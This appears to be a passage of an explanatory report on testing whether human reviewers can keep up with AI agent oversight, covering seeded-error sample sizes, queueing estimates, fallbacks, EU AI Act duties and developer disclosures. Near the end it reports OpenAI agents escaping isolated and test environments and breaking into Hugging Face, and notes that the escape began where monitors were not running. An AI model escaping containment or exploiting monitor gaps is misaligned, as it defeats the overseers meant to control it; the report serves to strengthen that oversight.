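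A trial should test loads above the claimed one. If the claim is 50 items an hour, a trial at that rate can show that the team passes, but not how close it is to failing. If detection holds steady at 55 and falls sharply at 60, the company knows roughly how much margin it has. The trial should also include a burst of items with a shared cause, since Waymo's assistants coped with the San Francisco blackout for hours before requests overwhelmed them.

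Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately breaking parts of a multi-agent system, for example by making one agent unavailable or corrupting its results, to see whether the other agents contain the damage. A company could count how many requests for human help each breakdown produces and use the highest count as the burst in its capacity estimate.

One suggested test is to ask reviewers to reconstruct a finished piece of work: what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The company would measure the accuracy of the answers, how long they take and how confident the reviewers feel. This could expose reviewers who approve work they do not understand, which approval times alone would not.

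Reviewers who know they are in a trial may try harder than usual, so the trial's results are probably somewhat optimistic. Planting faults in their ordinary work later can show how much of that performance lasts.

### Seeded errors and sample sizes

The number of seeded errors depends on what the company wants to establish. To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs about

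n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a catch rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 139, seeded errors. If reviewers catch 90% of them, the true rate is probably between 85% and 95%, so the result doesn't prove that the rate is at least 90%. To support that claim with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to catch at least 132 of the 139.

A smaller test is possible if the reviewers miss nothing. A team with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 59 seeded faults only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so a perfect score supports a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. However, a team that catches 99% of faults would still fail almost half of such tests by missing at least one seed. If the company decides beforehand to allow one miss, it needs 93 seeds. To support a rate of 99%, it needs 299 seeds with no misses, so a practical test cannot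 justify relying on human review alone for errors that could be catastrophic.

Finding out whether detection falls under load takes more seeds, because both rates are uncertain. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the number for each condition is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² = 196

or roughly 200 at normal load and 200 at peak load. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, four tests out of five will find a statistically significant difference. With only 50 seeds per condition, about seven tests out of ten would miss it. A company that ran such a test and found no significant effect of load would have learned very little.

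These formulas assume that the seeds are independent. If 139 seeds are copies of ten faults, a reviewer who spots one copy will look for the rest, and the test gives little more information than ten independent seeds would. The formulas also describe the reviewers who took part. Five people who catch 98% of faults and one who catches 50% average 90%, so the company should look at each person's results. To study the effect of load, it should test the same people in both conditions and vary the order.

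Above all, the faults planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of obvious faults and 40% of subtle ones. If nine out of ten planted faults are obvious, reviewers will catch about 90% of them. If half of the real faults are subtle, reviewers will catch only about 68% of those that occur in practice. A larger test with the same mix would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too high. Testers can correct this by planting each kind of fault separately and weighting the results by how common each kind is in practice.

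Reid and colleagues propose testing reviewers with both invented faults and replays of past near misses. The right answer for an invented fault is known in advance. For a past case, experts first work out the right answer with as much time as they need, and the company then compares it with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. Past cases are more realistic, but they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

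Seeds also change what reviewers expect. Suppose the team reviews 2,000 items a week and the company adds 20 seeds. If 4% of real items are faulty, the seeds raise the share to only 5%. If 0.1% are faulty, the seeds make faults eleven times as common, and reviewers will probably catch a larger share of them. At 20 a week, 139 seeds take seven weeks and 400 take twenty. Adding seeds faster shortens the trial but makes faults even more common. The company must also be able to block any seed a reviewer approves, so that a planted dangerous command never runs.

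### Small errors in the inputs

A team near full capacity can pass every test so far and still be at risk of long delays, because a small error in the estimated review time has a large effect on how long items wait. The table shows Erlang C results for six reviewers and 50 items an hour.

| Average review time | Utilisation | Average wait | Decided within 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 69% | 0.9 min | 99.7% |
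| 5.5 min | 76% | 1.7 min | 99% |
| 6 min | 83% | 3.5 min | 97% |
| 6.5 min | 90% | 8.3 min | 89% |
| 7 min | 97% | 39 min | 46% |

If reviews take a minute longer than expected, the average wait rises by 35 minutes, because spare capacity falls from 10 items an hour to 1.4, whereas reviews that are a minute shorter cut the wait by less than three minutes. The claim that 95% of items are reviewed within 30 minutes fails once the average review takes about 6.2 minutes. A full week of timing data cannot rule out an average that high, so those data alone cannot establish the claim.

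The company should vary the inputs together as well as one at a time. If reviews take 6.4 minutes and 53 items arrive an hour, each input is only 6 or 7% above its estimate, but the average wait rises to almost 16 minutes.

More precise measurement helps only up to a point, because the true average review time may change next month. Adding a seventh reviewer gives better protection. The team would then still decide 96% of items on time if reviews averaged 7 minutes, with an average wait of 3.4 minutes. An estimate should therefore include the longest average review time and the highest arrival rate at which the claim still holds, alongside the values the company expects.

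### Reviewer limits and fallbacks

Even a good estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the company has to decide in advance what happens when the team exceeds its limits. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer but give no figures for it. A trial can supply them. If the team of six catches 90% of faults at 50 items an hour and 80% at 60, and the deployment requires 90%, the limit is about 8 items an hour for each reviewer.

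Besides the warning signs described earlier, they suggest tracking how often the system escalates items and how often reviewers overrule it. The overrule rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate.

A trigger has to take effect before the deadline passes. When all six reviewers are busy, they finish about one item a minute, so an item that arrives behind 15 waiting items takes an average of 22 minutes, including its own review. A company might set the trigger at 15 waiting items. In the model, this trigger is met about 4% of the time even when nothing is wrong, so the response should be one the company can tolerate fairly often, such as pausing its least urgent agents.

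Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, undo prepared actions or switch to manual work. Without these powers, reviewers can reject individual items but cannot reduce the load. Switching to manual work is the least reliable option. If the AI system handles 200 items an hour and people review 50 of them, the same people cannot do all 200 by hand.

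A capacity estimate must include the reviewer time that some safeguards take up. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving a share of decisions entirely to people so that they keep their skills. If that share is 5% of the 50 items each hour, and a decision without AI takes 20 minutes instead of 6, this adds 35 minutes of work an hour and raises the six reviewers' utilisation from 83% to 93%.

OpenAI has adopted fallbacks that limit how long a process can run while it waits for human review. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the service that stops research jobs. After Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most 35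 more seconds. If the service itself fails, it denies all requests. With these fallbacks, a shortage of reviewers interrupts research instead of leaving a suspicious agent running.

### Changes that void a validation

A validation covers one combination of AI system, work, people and rules. If any of these changes, the old results may no longer apply.

| Change | What it can alter | What to test again |
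|---|---|---|
| New model version | Length of outputs, kinds of fault, how rare faults are | Review times, and detection with new kinds of seed |
| New mix of tasks | Average review time and its spread | Review times for the new tasks, then the predicted delay |
| New staff | Speed and detection | Both, for each new reviewer |
| Changed escalation threshold | Arrival rate, difficulty of items, share that are faulty | Everything, including the trial at peak load |

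A small change in staffing can remove much of a team's spare capacity. If one of the six reviewers leaves and the replacement needs 9 minutes per item, the team can finish 56.7 items an hour instead of 60. That lowers output by less than 6% but removes a third of the spare capacity.

A better AI model can also make a claimed detection rate false. Suppose faults fall from 40 per 1,000 items to 10, and reviewers, who now see fewer of them, catch 70% instead of 90%. The 90% claim is then false, although missed faults have fallen from 4 to 3 per 1,000 items. A company should therefore track missed faults per 1,000 items as well as the detection rate, or it may treat an improvement as a failure.

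Besanson argues that nobody should set an escalation rule separately from the staffing that supports it. He also recommends giving every rule and threshold an owner, a record of who approved it, an effective date and a history of changes. This would make it much harder for an engineer to lower a threshold without anyone checking whether the reviewers can handle the additional items.

If a supplier replaces its model every two months, the results of a seven-week test in the live stream will be nearly out of date when the test ends. The company using the model could instead keep a library of seeded errors, test reviewers on the new version's output before switching, and stay on the old version until they pass.

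Some changes, such as a gradual loss of attention among reviewers, happen without anyone deciding on them. A company that plants 20 known errors a week could investigate whenever reviewers catch 15 or fewer. If reviewers' true catch rate is 90%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. It would raise an alarm in 37% of weeks if the rate fell to 80%, and in 76% if it fell to 70%. Weekly checks of this size can reveal a large drop quickly, but a smaller decline may take several weeks to notice.

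### What the EU AI Act requires

In the passages that Besanson quotes, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to decide not to use a system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias.

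The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

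Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amending regulation, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. For some of those products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those on oversight, where other EU law gives at least equal protection.

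Neither article explicitly requires evidence of review capacity or sets a detection rate, a maximum delay or a number of items per reviewer. The Act specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Providers must document that their systems meet the requirements, including those on oversight, but the Act does not prescribe a test of reviewers under load. In the report by Langer and colleagues, Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few technical specifications for oversight and that it is an open question when oversight counts as sufficiently effective.

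Besanson reads Article 14 more strictly, holding that a system fails it if the expected wait exceeds the reversibility window. This is a reasonable reading of "effectively", and a regulator could also argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. But courts have not ruled on his interpretation, because the duties do not yet apply.

The gap is harder to close because duties are divided between the provider and the deployer, and a capacity estimate needs information from both. The provider knows how the system fails but may not know how many reviewers each customer has. The deployer knows its staffing, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. Standards could require providers to publish typical review times and sets of seeded errors, and require deployers to test their own teams with this material.

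The transition rules cover only some of the changes that void a validation. If a type of system is already on the market before the relevant date, its provider does not have to meet the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. A deployer could halve its review team or double the review volume without changing the design.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers also rely on people to review suspicious activity by their own agents. OpenAI has published some of its response times. In September 2026, one of its models reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it 3 minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

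A 3-minute wait is fast, but it is one case with a single alert, and it doesn't show how long the twentieth alert would wait if twenty arrived together. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes that eWeek describes, and Control Room had needed its full 35 seconds, the agent could have run for about 46 minutes after the breach.

OpenAI also replayed an incident from July, in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene. With that much time, even a slow review would probably have been soon enough. But Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that the company ran the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.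 The replay tested whether the monitors would raise an alert, so OpenAI's claim about its responders remains a prediction.

The July incident began in evaluations where these monitors were not running, so no alerts from them could have reached reviewers, however much free time those reviewers had. A capacity estimate must therefore state which activity enters the review stage. Coverage has since grown. In March, OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents examined their work only after a session had ended (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). By October, the company was checking this work at the end of each turn and moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*).

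NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first filter to the next automated reviewer. This checks the first filter but does not measure what human reviewers miss, and the most sensitive activity skips that filter.

These disclosures lack the figures an outsider would need to estimate capacity. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many responders are on duty, how long alerts wait at busy times, or what share of seeded errors its responders catch. Anthropic has disclosed how many flagged transcripts people read each week, but apparently not how many reviewers it has or how long they take. OpenAI could usefully publish how often the 30-minute limit runs out before anyone has reached a decision. That figure would reveal a shortage of reviewers without exposing how the monitors work.

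### Reversible and low-stakes outputs

A company might reasonably object that all this is excessive for outputs that do little harm and are easy to correct, such as product labels in an online shop. If a realistic seed takes half an hour to write and 6 minutes to review, 400 seeds take 240 hours, which costs €12,000 at €50 an hour.

Suppose the team reviews 2,000 items a week, 80 of them faulty, and the test shows that detection has fallen from 90% to 80%, a drop that would otherwise have lasted 50 weeks. Correcting it prevents 8 missed faults a week, or 400 in all, so the test pays for itself if a missed fault costs more than €30. If the test has only a one-in-five chance of finding such a problem, a missed fault must cost more than €150, and few wrong product labels cost that much.

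But six reviewers working 40 hours also cost €12,000 a week. At a detection rate of 90% they catch 72 faults a week, so the review is worth its cost only if a missed fault costs more than about €167. In this example, whenever the review is worth doing, the test is too. If missed faults cost too little to justify the test, the company should reconsider the review first.

Reid and colleagues suggest a similar division, with automated rules handling low-risk, reversible actions and people reviewing actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new, that affect outsiders, or about which the system has low confidence. For product labels, people could check a random sample afterwards, which needs no seeded errors and no deadline. The company would still have to confirm that the errors are reversible, because a wrong price is easy to correct on a website but harder to undo once a thousand customers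 have ordered at that price.

The objection is stronger for small deployments, because a small team needs as many seeds as a large one. For one reviewer with a sixth of the work, and a one-in-five chance of finding a problem, the same test would pay for itself only if a missed fault cost more than €900, while the review would be worthwhile above €167. Between those figures, it makes sense to review without the full test. The company could still time the reviews, watch the queue, set a fallback, and plant a few dozen seeds to rule out a very low detection rate. If reviewers caught only 5 out of 30, roughly as Anthropic's testers did, the problem would be clear without planting 400.
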